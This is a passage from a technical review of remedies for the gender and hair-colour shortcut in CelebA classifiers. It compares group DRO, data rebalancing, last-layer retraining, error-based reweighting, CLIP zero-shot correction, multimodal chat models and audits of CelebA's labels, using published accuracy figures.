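Group DRO removes the advantage of using gender, but it also stops the rarity of blond hair from biasing the network towards "not blond". Both changes should raise accuracy on blond men. The normally distributed hair scores used earlier give a rough estimate of how much each contributes when the scores stay fixed and only the thresholds for "blond" change.

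| What the thresholds weight equally | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture | 96% | 99.7% | 81% | 43% | 94.9% |
| The two hair classes | 86% | 98% | 94% | 69% | 91.9% |
| All four groups | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.4% |

In the last row, gender no longer helps to predict hair colour, so the best rule uses the same threshold for everyone. The resulting 90% is close to the 88.9% that group DRO reached with its best settings. A network might therefore get most of the improvement by changing how it uses the evidence it already has, without getting any better at recognising hair colour.

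The calculation also shows why the rise in worst-group accuracy overstates the role of gender. Accuracy on blond men rises by 47 points between the first row and the last. A rule that ignored gender but still minimised the average error would reach 74%, accounting for 31 of those points. If the hair classes are balanced first, removing the use of gender adds only the last 21.

A cleaner experiment would remove the correlation but keep blond hair just as rare. For example, a training set could contain 1,387 blond and about 7,900 non-blond pictures of each gender. If the rarity of blond hair and its correlation with gender were the only causes, accuracy should be about 74% for both blond men and blond women. A remaining gap would suggest that one group's hair is harder to classify. The remedies in this section do not separate these causes.

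### Rebalancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues tested simpler remedies that leave the loss function unchanged. They balanced the hair classes or the groups, either by discarding pictures until all were equal in size or by showing the network pictures from the smaller ones more often. For each method they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

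| Training | Needs group labels for training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| Equal classes, by discarding | No | 79.9 ± 3.3% |
| Equal classes, by sampling more often | No | 82.9 ± 2.2% |
| Equal groups, by sampling more often | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| Equal groups, by discarding | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1% |

The differences on CelebA were not statistically significant, either among the methods that train with group labels or among those that train without them. Group DRO therefore has no clear advantage over balancing the groups on this task, although it was 8 points better than any other method on a language task.

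Ordinary training scored 79.7%, nearly twice the 41.1% in the 2019 experiment. The networks had the same design and pretraining, and neither loss function used the Male label. The difference came from the learning rate, penalty, batch size and stopping point, which were chosen using that label. Minimising the average loss therefore does not always produce a network that misses most blond men.

This result does not contradict the argument that using gender lowers the average error. Idrissi and colleagues did not report average accuracy, and it may have been lower for the selected network.

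#### What discarding pictures shows

Cutting all four groups to the size of the smallest, blond men, leaves 5,548 pictures, about 3% of the training set. A network trained on these still reached 85.6% worst-group accuracy, so 1,387 pictures of blond men are enough to learn from. The extra pictures in the other groups add little to worst-group accuracy, and they can lower it if they restore the correlation.

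Discarding examples to balance the groups also works without a strong penalty or early stopping. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only networks trained without either, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by 1.5 points with discarding, 12 points with sampling smaller groups more often, and 10.3 points with group DRO. This agrees with the theory that removing examples can move the maximum-margin boundary, but giving them more weight does not.

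### Retraining only the last layer

A network such as ResNet-50 turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed *deep feature reweighting*, which keeps the features fixed and retrains only the last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining this layer alone gives results similar to group DRO.

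*HSFM* lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% and an average accuracy of 91.3% on CelebA for retraining just the last layer on group-balanced pictures. In a ResNet-50, that layer has about 4,000 of the network's roughly 24 million weights. The balanced pictures come from the validation set, where the smallest of the four groups, blond men, has 182 pictures, so the balanced set can have at most 728.

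Retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so their features must already contain enough information to recognise blond hair on most men. The original last layer either gave this information too little weight compared with signs of gender, or set the threshold for predicting "blond" too high. This is evidence against any theory in which learning gender prevents the network from learning what men's hair looks like. Gradient starvation could still have weakened the features but not removed them.

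The experiment does not show where the features came from. Nearly all of these networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have had useful features for hair before training on CelebA. In a test on three other tasks, *HSFM* retrained only the last layer on features from ImageNet alone. Accuracy on types of car was 32.8%, compared with 82.7% when the earlier layers had also been trained on the task. On flowers, it was 87.7%, compared with 96.0%. The usefulness of ImageNet features therefore varies greatly by task, and a similar comparison on hair colour would show how much CelebA training contributes.

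Good accuracy after retraining also doesn't prove that the last layer ignores gender. If men's hair is harder to see, the retrained layer could compensate by requiring less evidence of blond hair for men, so it would still use gender, but in a different way than before.

### Remedies without group labels in training

Labelling every training picture with its bias attribute is expensive, and developers may not know which attribute to label. Several methods instead use the network's own errors, on the assumption that pictures it gets wrong or learns late are likely to conflict with the shortcut.

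#### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, −ln p, this multiplies each picture's influence on the weights by p^q. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for a picture with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. The first network therefore concentrates on pictures it already gets right and mostly ignores the exceptions.

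The second network uses the usual loss but gives each picture the weight

W = (first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

where both losses are −ln p. Suppose the first network gives a blond man a 5% chance of being blond and the second gives him 40%. Their losses are 3.00 and 0.92, so his picture has a weight of 0.77. For a blond woman with probabilities of 95% and 80%, the losses are 0.05 and 0.22 and the weight is only 0.19.

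On the hair-colour task, bias-conflicting accuracy rose from 52.52% to 81.24%, close to group DRO's 83.40%. Group-balanced accuracy rose from 70.25% to 84.24%. Accuracy on the bias-aligned groups, inferred from these figures, fell only slightly, from 88.0% to 87.2%.

The method works only if the first network is strongly biased. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with the usual loss on coloured digits, the second network scored 49.9% instead of 74.0%, no better than ordinary training. A network trained with the usual loss learns something about shape as well as colour, so its errors are less reliable for identifying digits with an unusual colour.

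#### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure. They train a network for a short time, collect the training pictures it gets wrong, and train a second network on a set in which those pictures appear many times. If E is the set of errors and λ the number of repeats, the second network minimises

λ × (total loss on pictures in E) + (total loss on all other pictures)

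On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. Learning from Failure reached 77.2% on the worst group in the same comparison.

Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to examine the error set. It contained 94.7% of the blond men in the training set, but blond men made up only 9.4% of the error set. Based on the paper's figures, the error set had about 14,000 pictures, and roughly three-quarters showed blond women. Most of the first network's errors were therefore on the rare hair class, regardless of gender.

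Repeating these pictures therefore makes blond hair much more common in training without removing its link to women. With λ = 20, blond women would make up about 53% of the pictures the second network sees and blond men about 6%, so women would still account for nearly 90% of the blond pictures. Much of the gain may come from correcting for the rarity of blond hair, so it is weak evidence about the role of gender.

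An experiment on Waterbirds supports the idea that the mix of groups matters more than the particular errors. Replacing each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%. Leaving out the waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned but belong to the rarer class, lowered it to 80.7%.

The method may also be sensitive to details of training. Idrissi and colleagues got 75.6% with it on CelebA (standard deviation 7.7 points), which was lower than their result for ordinary training.

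#### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu and colleagues combine the use of errors with last-layer retraining. They train a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training set and retrain its last layer on the other 20%. In this second step, a picture with label y has a weight proportional to

β_y × exp(−γp)

Here p is the probability the original network gave to the correct label, β_y corrects for the size of the hair class, and γ controls how much the method emphasises errors. With γ = 4, an image of a blond man with p = 0.1 has about 25 times the weight of an image of a blond woman with p = 0.9. With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes, so comparing results at γ = 0 and at a positive γ would show how much emphasising errors adds.

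The original network can be fully trained, because the method looks for the network's errors on pictures it was not trained on. On Waterbirds, setting γ to 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to an equal split, without any group labels. Penalizing changes to the last layer limits how much accuracy the common groups lose.

### Group labels in the validation set

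These methods adjust the weights without group labels, but their developers still use the labels to choose the settings. These settings are the constant q in Learning from Failure, the length of the first training run and the number of repeats in Just Train Twice, and γ in automatic feature reweighting. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA of choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead. They included a version of distributionally robust optimisation that needs no group labels and minimises the loss on whichever pictures are currently hardest.

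| Method | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest pictures | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When settings were chosen without group labels, all three methods had lower worst-group accuracy than the 47.2% that ordinary training reached when its settings were chosen with group labels. Choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour long training with a weak penalty, because this suits the common groups.

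Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern across four datasets. Selecting models by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Ordinary training lost 15.6 points and group DRO lost 14.9. Having group labels for validation improved worst-group accuracy by more than the difference between most pairs of methods.

Only a few gender labels may be necessary. Liu and colleagues chose the settings again using only a twentieth of the CelebA validation set (993 pictures), and Just Train Twice still reached 82.2%. A random sample of that size contains only about nine blond men. But somebody still has to know that gender is the attribute to label.

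### A comparison with very little data

In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender ran a comparison with even fewer examples, cutting CelebA to 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, each hair class was 98% one gender. In the asymmetric version, women made up 98% of the blond pictures but only half of the others. Each rare group had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The study also cites earlier benchmarks that found mixed results for remedies, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the best of them.

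They first trained a ResNet-18 from random weights in the ordinary way, then applied five remedies to it. Three of these are based on methods for explaining a network's decisions:

- *P-ClArC* finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to gender and removes that component from every picture.
- *RR-ClArC* keeps the component but penalises the network for responding to it.
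- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* edits pictures until the network changes its answer. A second classifier then checks whether the hair colour really changed. If it did not, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label. This is a different method from the one of the same name that Jung and colleagues tested.

The table gives accuracy on the large test set, when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones.

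| Method | Balanced, symmetric | Worst group, symmetric | Balanced, asymmetric | Worst group, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72.7% | 38.2% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 73.1% | 35.8% | 76.9% | 41.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.0% | 39.4% | 77.2% | 43.0% |
| P-ClArC | 74.4% | 38.8% | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5% | 55.8% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 79.1% | 52.1% | 87.2% | 67.9% |

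Last-layer retraining and group DRO hardly helped, but neither was tested in its usual form. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training pictures, all of which the network already classified correctly. They applied group DRO to the finished network instead of using it from the start. In both cases there was almost no loss left to reduce, as in the 2019 experiment where group DRO made no difference.

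Counterfactual knowledge distillation had an advantage over the others because the second classifier, which stood in for a human expert, had been trained on data with equal numbers from each group. Its judgements therefore added information from outside the 1,000 pictures.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are the most informative about the cause because they change how the network responds to gender, not just how much weight each group gets. In the asymmetric version, they raised worst-group accuracy by 15 and 25 points, which supports the view that the network was using gender. However, P-ClArC gained less than a point in the symmetric version. The direction it removes depends on very few pictures from the rare group, so it may miss part of what the network treats as gender or include something else.

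#### Choosing a model with two examples

With only two validation pictures of a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one network classifies 40% of blond men correctly and another classifies 70% correctly. On two random pictures of blond men, the better network scores higher only 56% of the time, the two tie 31% of the time, and the worse network scores higher 12% of the time. Searching over many settings makes this problem worse because it gives poor networks more chances to get both pictures right.

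Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC to the asymmetric version of the hair-colour task. Validation accuracy was highest when the method removed the gender component in an early layer, but test accuracy was highest when it did so in a middle layer. They conclude that choosing models by validation accuracy is unreliable when the rare groups are this small.

They also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps of what the network relied on for each picture. On the hair-colour task, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender, so they could not run the methods with automatic labels. The background may have been a second shortcut that arose by chance in such a small sample.

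### Recent results on altered versions of CelebA

*HSFM*, from March 2026, reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% without using group labels to train the network, though it uses them in the validation set to choose its settings. Like last-layer retraining, the method keeps the earlier layers fixed. It starts with the features of a balanced sample of blond and non-blond training pictures, then adjusts those features so that a last layer trained on them should do well on the validation pictures with the highest loss.

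This result uses the usual test set, but its training set has equal numbers of blond and non-blond pictures, which makes it easier in one respect than the standard one. Most of the paper's figures for other methods come from earlier work: 88.3% for last-layer retraining, 88.9% for group DRO and 89.3% for a method that mixes training pictures from different groups. The whole range amounts to fewer than two pictures of blond men, far below the sampling error.

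A second experiment used the version of CelebA with 100 training pictures in each of two rare groups. With features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, *HSFM* raised worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The test set had 100 pictures per group, so this result is not comparable with the 89.2%.

The best results on the ordinary test set have changed little since 2019. Group DRO reached 88.9% that year, and Bayat and colleagues reported 90.5% in 2024, a difference within sampling error. The calculation with fixed hair scores gives a possible reason. If there is a limit to how well a network can separate the two hair classes, equalising accuracy across the groups brings each to about 90%, and further progress would require better recognition of hair or more accurate labels.

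### Accuracy lost by other groups

Critics object that some fairness methods reduce a disparity by making predictions worse for the groups that were doing well, which is known as *levelling down*. In the strict sense of the term, nobody benefits. For instance, a classifier could close the gap between blond women and blond men by labelling more blond women as not blond.

Worst-group accuracy gives some protection against this, because it cannot rise unless the worst-off group does better. Measures of the gap between groups have no such protection. The remedies above did help blond men, but most of them also lowered average accuracy. On the 19,962 test pictures, the published figures imply roughly these changes:

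| Remedy | Average accuracy, before and after | More blond men correct | More errors on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 94.9% to 92.9% | 74 | 470 |
| *HSFM* | 95.8% to 90.6% | 105 | 1,150 |
| Just Train Twice | 95.6% to 88.0% | 61 | 1,580 |

(The table assumes that blond men are still the worst group after the remedy. If they are not, both of the last two columns should be higher.)

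Group DRO made about six extra errors on other people for each additional blond man it got right, and Just Train Twice made about 26. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether each group or each person should count equally. A developer who wants the fewest total errors would reject all three remedies. One who thinks that no group should face a 50% error rate might accept them, but would still prefer group DRO to Just Train Twice, which is less accurate on both measures.

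Only part of this loss in average accuracy comes from ignoring gender. In the calculation with fixed hair scores, a rule that ignores gender but still minimises the average error is 94.0% accurate, less than a point below the best rule that uses gender. Treating all groups equally lowers the average by a further 3.6 points, because the classifier then calls many more non-blond people blond. A developer who only wanted the classifier to ignore gender could therefore accept just the smaller loss, which would leave accuracy on blond men at about 74%.

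Delzer and Bender's study shows that raising accuracy for the worst group can lower it for the others. In the asymmetric version, RR-ClArC raised the worst group's accuracy from 40.6% to 66.1%, but the average over the other three groups fell from 88.1% to 82.8%. Counterfactual knowledge distillation raised the worst group's accuracy by about as much, and the average over the other three rose to 93.6%. Accuracy for blond men can therefore improve without lowering accuracy for the other groups, at least when the method can use extra information.

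## Pretrained image-text models on the hair-colour task

A model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can label hair colour without any training on the CelebA task. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and one that does the same for a phrase. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the web, so that a picture's embedding became similar to its own caption's embedding and dissimilar to those of other captions.

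To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair" and "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". Let z be the picture's embedding and w(y) the embedding of the phrase for class y, both scaled to length 1. The prediction is the class with the larger similarity,

s(y) = z · w(y)

Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification. It doesn't use CelebA's group counts, so the model can't learn from them that most people in the pictures are not blond or that most of the blond people are women. Any bias has to come from the web data or the wording of the phrases.

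Captions that mention blond hair mainly for women could produce such a bias. *SAGE* (2025) gives a theorem on how an association between a class phrase, a picture and a spurious feature can shift the prediction towards the wrong class. For example, a poorly lit picture of a dark-haired woman might have a similarity of 0.22 to "dark hair" and 0.21 to "blonde hair". If the embedding for "blonde hair" is also close to the one for "woman", and this raises the second similarity by 0.02, the model predicts "blonde hair" instead.

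### Zero-shot accuracy on CelebA

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* lists results for three versions of CLIP and two similar models, ALIGN and AltCLIP. ViT-B/32 is a smaller vision transformer than ViT-L/14. The last two columns give results for phrases that also mention gender, such as "a photo of a male celebrity with blonde hair".

| Model | Worst group | Average | Worst group, gender in phrases | Average, gender in phrases |
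|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 69.69% | 81.58% | 70.59% | 79.48% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.89% | 84.27% | 74.90% | 80.38% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | 81.20% | 68.94% | 77.86% |
| ALIGN | 77.2% | 81.8% | 67.4% | 78.3% |
| AltCLIP | 79.7% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 82.3% |

Ordinary training in the 2019 experiment produced a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% and an average accuracy of 94.8%. The zero-shot models do much better on their worst group but make three to four times as many errors overall. Their average accuracies are all below the 87% that a classifier would score by labelling every test picture "not blond". The larger transformer does worse than the smaller one on both measures.

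Mentioning gender in the phrases lowered worst-group accuracy for four of the five models, by almost 10 points for ALIGN, so naming the bias attribute evidently does not stop a model from being affected by it.

#### Which group fails

The paper names dark-haired men, not blond men, as the worst group. It does not give accuracies for the individual groups, but its worst-group figures allow a partial check. The test set has 180 blond men, so accuracy on that group could be 73.33% or 73.89%, but not the 73.35% reported for ViT-L/14. ResNet-50's 69.69% is also impossible. However, ViT-B/32's 78.89% matches 142 out of 180, so blond men may be the worst group for that model.

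The average accuracies also imply that the most common error is calling people blond when they are not. ViT-L/14 averages 81.2% on a test set in which 87% of the people are not blond, so its accuracy on those people must be between 78% and 82%. It therefore calls about a fifth of them blond, while the networks that Hooker and colleagues trained on CelebA did so for less than 3%. A classifier that predicts "blond" this often will recognise more blond men, whether or not it uses gender.

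If CLIP had learned that men are rarely blond, non-blond men should be among the easiest for it to classify, but they are not. The wording of the phrases may explain this. CLIP has to match each image to either "dark hair" or "blonde hair", and neither describes the grey-haired and bald men in CelebA's "not blond" class. Comparing "blonde hair" with several phrases, including "grey hair" and "bald", would test this explanation.

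Researchers disagree about whether CLIP uses gender on this task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that models trained on images and captions in this way did not learn CelebA's correlation between gender and hair colour. *SegDebias* (2025) cites earlier work in which CLIP often relied on gendered facial features, such as the eyes or nose, to predict hair colour. The accuracies above cannot show which is right, because they also depend on the phrases and the missing base rate. Editing the face while keeping the hair the same, as Jung and colleagues did for networks trained on CelebA, would be a more direct test.

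### Correcting the similarities

Density-aware translation, published in June 2026, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adjusts the similarities. It lowers the score for a group when the picture looks unlike typical pictures of that group. On CelebA it works as follows:

1. **Collect reference pictures.** For each of the four groups, the method selects 128 validation pictures whose average embedding is close to the average for the whole group.
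2. **Compare the picture with phrases.** It calculates the similarity s(y, a) between the new picture and a phrase for each combination of hair colour y and gender a. It also calculates the similarity s(y) to each phrase that mentions only hair.
3. **Measure how unusual the picture is.** Let d(z) be the distance from the new picture to its tenth-nearest reference picture in a group. The method divides d(z) by the same distance for each of the ten nearest reference pictures, then averages the ten ratios. The result, D(y, a), is about 1 for a typical member of the group and larger for an unusual one.
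4. **Correct the similarities.** Each group's score becomes s(y, a) / D(y, a).
5. **Choose a hair colour.** For each colour, the method averages the two corrected scores and s(y). It then predicts the colour with the highest single score, counting both the group scores and these averages.

Suppose an image of a dark-haired man has a similarity of 0.24 to the phrase for dark-haired men and 0.25 to the phrase for blond men. If D is 1.0 for dark-haired men and 1.2 for blond men, dividing each similarity by its D gives corrected scores of 0.24 and 0.21, so the model now classifies him as dark-haired.

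| CLIP version | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.69% to 80.79% | 81.58% to 87.09% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.89% to 78.53% | 84.27% to 87.09% |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.35% to 85.35% | 81.20% to 86.54% |

(The main results list 84.94% for the worst group with ViT-L/14, but the gap of 1.19 points printed beside it matches the 85.35% given in an appendix.)

The correction improved worst-group accuracy for two of the three models. An earlier method, TIE, which shifts the image embeddings using phrases about gender, had already reached 84.60% with ViT-L/14 and 82.63% with ViT-B/32. The ViT-B/32 figure is well above the result with the correction.

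After the correction, blond men are probably the worst group again for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The two models' worst-group accuracies correspond to 143 and 139 correct answers out of 177, and no other group in the test set is nearly that small. A few blond men may be missing from this version of the data.

The paper calls the method zero-shot because it does not train the model, but it uses 512 CelebA reference pictures with known hair colour and gender. A variant that predicts gender from phrases does almost as well with ViT-L/14, at 84.93%. The reference pictures reflect CelebA's definition of "not blond", which includes grey hair and baldness, so part of the gain may come from a better definition of the classes. Last-layer retraining of a CelebA network, which needs a similar number of labelled pictures, did better on both measures. Training a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of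 the same 512 pictures would show how much the density correction adds.

#### Rewording the phrases

Replacing "male" and "female" with an average over synonyms such as "man", "gentleman" and "boy" changed the corrected ViT-L/14 result by only 0.3 points. The synonyms had a larger effect on the variant that predicts gender, raising its worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 from 78.53% to 81.92%.

The choice of noun can affect the result more than the rest of the sentence does. On Waterbirds, the same variant reached 79.75% with phrases about "water" and "land" backgrounds, but 67.44% with the broader terms "fluid" and "ground". Keeping the original nouns but changing the rest of the sentence moved the result by at most 2.3 points.

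### Whitening the features

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on the features of an existing network. Like last-layer retraining, it can only change the weight on each feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, from September 2026, shows that a linear probe relies more on features that vary a lot across the dataset.

The preference comes from keeping the weights small. Let λₖ be the variance of the features along direction k, and let vₖ be the effect on the output of moving one standard deviation in that direction. The squared weight norm is

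Σ vₖ² / λₖ

Suppose gender varies along a direction with variance 25 and hair colour along one with variance 1. To have the same effect on the output, hair colour needs a weight five times as large, which adds 25 times as much to the squared norm. A probe trained to keep its weights small will therefore rely more on gender, even if hair colour predicts the label better.

*Whitening* removes this difference. It centres the features, rotates them so that they are uncorrelated, and divides each by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so equal effects on the output require equally large weights. Scaling each original feature separately is not enough, because correlated features can still combine into a direction with a large variance.

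In the paper's artificial data, a shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time and has five times the scale of the core feature. According to the theorem for large datasets, when there are more noise inputs than examples, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the whitened classifier's output and the shortcut only about 0.02. For a linear model with centred features, the earlier remedy of spectral decoupling, with a target of zero, is equivalent to training on whitened features with a penalty on the squared weights.

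Whitening ResNet-50 features, which needed no group labels, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points and also significantly improved it on CelebA. But adding whitening to last-layer retraining on balanced groups or to automatic feature reweighting did not significantly improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, perhaps because these methods had already reduced the preference for high-variance features.

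Whitening helps only if the shortcut has a larger variance than the correct feature. It can also amplify noise in directions with little variance, so the researchers adjust their variance estimates.

These experiments did not use CLIP, and whitening is less suitable for zero-shot classification. In the density-aware translation experiments on Waterbirds, whitening raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 31.93% to 47.20%, but average accuracy fell from 83.72% to 52.31%, little better than guessing. The argument about small weights does not apply to zero-shot classification, because nobody trains a classifier on the whitened features. Whitening may also remove differences in scale that help match images with text.

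### Multimodal chat models

Chat models that accept pictures can answer a question about hair colour directly. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024, whether the person in each CelebA picture had blond hair.

| Hair colour | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 96.63% | 98.28% |
| Non-blond | 81.70% | 74.84% |

The worst group is now non-blond women rather than blond men. Like CLIP, the model predicts "blond" too often, judged by CelebA's labels. Weighted by the test set's group sizes, these accuracies average only about 80.5%. The model predicts "blond" more often for women than for men with the same labelled hair colour, as it would if it relied on gender. Light brown hair could have the same effect if it is more common among non-blond women than among non-blond men.

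Hosseini and colleagues argue that the remaining gap means little because many of the disputed pictures are ambiguous even to people. Their examples show people labelled blond whom the model classified as not blond. The model makes the opposite error far more often, so these examples do not explain most of the disagreements.

The same paper found a much larger effect on Waterbirds, where Qwen2-VL recognised 96.03% of landbirds on land but 64.02% of those on water. A model that does well on blond men may therefore still rely on shortcuts in other tasks, although the Waterbirds images, which are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, may also confuse the model.

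#### Tests with everyday pictures

For their main experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest cues, meaning things that often appear near an object, and an object detector to find pictures with and without them. They then asked chat models whether the object was present. The newest model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B from February 2026, recognised objects in COCO 96.9% of the time with the strongest cue present and 86.4% without it. When the object was absent, the cue raised the rate at which the model wrongly reported it from 0.3% to 6.8%. These figures are for each object's strongest cue, so a typical cue would have less effect.

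Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started instead with 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella in sunny weather. For each question, the researchers then generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

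| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The scores on the original pictures are low partly because the researchers chose only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. The scores show that other models share many of GPT-4o's errors, but they don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use.

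The same selection makes the tests of remedies harder to interpret. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, but almost any change to answers that are usually wrong will improve the score. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures raised its accuracy on unfamiliar cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but reduced its performance on ordinary questions by about 14%. The model may have learned partly to avoid the obvious answer.

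More recent work also focuses on backgrounds and nearby objects. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) trains chat models, including Qwen3.5-9B, to recognise an object when it is visible but not when the image shows only its usual background. It reports that this reduces false sightings. Of these three studies of chat models, only *SpurLens* includes CelebA, and its result for a small 2024 model may not hold for today's much stronger models.

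### Possible contamination

CelebA's pictures came from the internet and have been available to researchers since 2015, so the training data of a model pretrained on the web may include some of them. It may also include other photographs of the same celebrities, with captions that describe their hair. CelebA's training and test sets contain different people, but this separation doesn't keep the people in the test set out of web training data.

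The models are less likely to have memorised CelebA's labels than its pictures. The labels are in a separate file, so a model would have to match them to the right images, unless somebody had rewritten them as captions. The results also show little sign of memorised labels. A model that had memorised them should agree with them closely, but Qwen2-VL and the uncorrected versions of CLIP agree with them less often than a classifier that always answers "not blond".

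A model that recognises a blond actor might still predict his hair colour from what it learned about him in training, rather than from the picture. This would raise accuracy on blond men without reducing any reliance it has on gender. Testing on new photographs of people who are not famous would avoid this problem, especially if researchers took the photographs after the model's training data ended.

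## Audits of CelebA's labels and of the benchmark

Most of the accuracies above were calculated as if CelebA's labels were correct. Liu and colleagues wrote that a professional company had assigned the labels, but gave no estimate of how accurate they were. Other researchers have since checked them, and some have also asked whether the hair-colour task is a valid test of remedies and whether anyone should still use it.

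### How consistently people label the pictures

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues first had two annotators independently mark all forty attributes on 1,000 random CelebA pictures. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the pictures for only twelve attributes. On high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they agreed about half the time, as would be expected by chance.

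The annotators disagreed about Male on 23 pictures and about blond hair on 101, so blond hair is not one of the twelve. They disagreed about brown hair on 284. Many of these disagreements were probably about whether hair was light brown or blond.

The second check compared the labels on duplicate photographs. The same photograph often appears on several websites with different brightness or editing, and CelebA contains many such copies. Wu and colleagues used a face-recognition network to find 5,068 pairs and confirmed them by eye. Both copies should have the same labels, but the blond label differed in 112 pairs and the Male label in 12.

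These pairs include 1,606 pictures labelled blond, and 112 of those (7%) have a copy labelled non-blond. As a rough estimate, random inconsistency in labelling should therefore lower a good classifier's accuracy on blond pictures by no more than about 7 points. This estimate does not account for mistakes that the labellers made on both copies.

*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) also reports many repeated images, as well as errors in the names. In CelebA, two actresses with similar names share one entry. In CelebA or an older face dataset that the study also examined, some people had several entries because their names, nearly always non-Western, were spelled in different ways. If this happened in CelebA, the same person could be in both the training and test sets.

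### Error rates

For the twelve consistently labelled attributes, Wu and colleagues compared CelebA's labels with the agreed judgement of two people. They used at least 500 pictures marked "yes" and 500 marked "no" for each attribute. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Errors among "yes" labels | Errors among "no" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Grey hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
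| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Moustache | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

They did not estimate an error rate for blond hair, because the annotators had disagreed about it too often. *MAAD-Face*, by Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), reports a smaller check that includes blond hair. Three people judged 50 pictures with each label and 50 without. For blond hair, their judgements matched the label on 47 of the 50 pictures in each group. With so few pictures, the true share of wrong blond labels could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

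The same three people found no errors in the Male label, while Wu and colleagues found 21 among 500 pictures marked male, a rate of 4.2%. At that rate, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about one time in eight, so the two results are compatible.

The duplicates are harder to reconcile with a 4.2% error rate. At that rate, about 190 of the 4,488 duplicates marked male should be mislabelled. If these errors were random, nearly all would produce a pair with conflicting labels, but only 12 pairs conflict. Either the labellers usually made the same mistake on both copies, or the annotators, who saw only cropped faces, misjudged some of the people.

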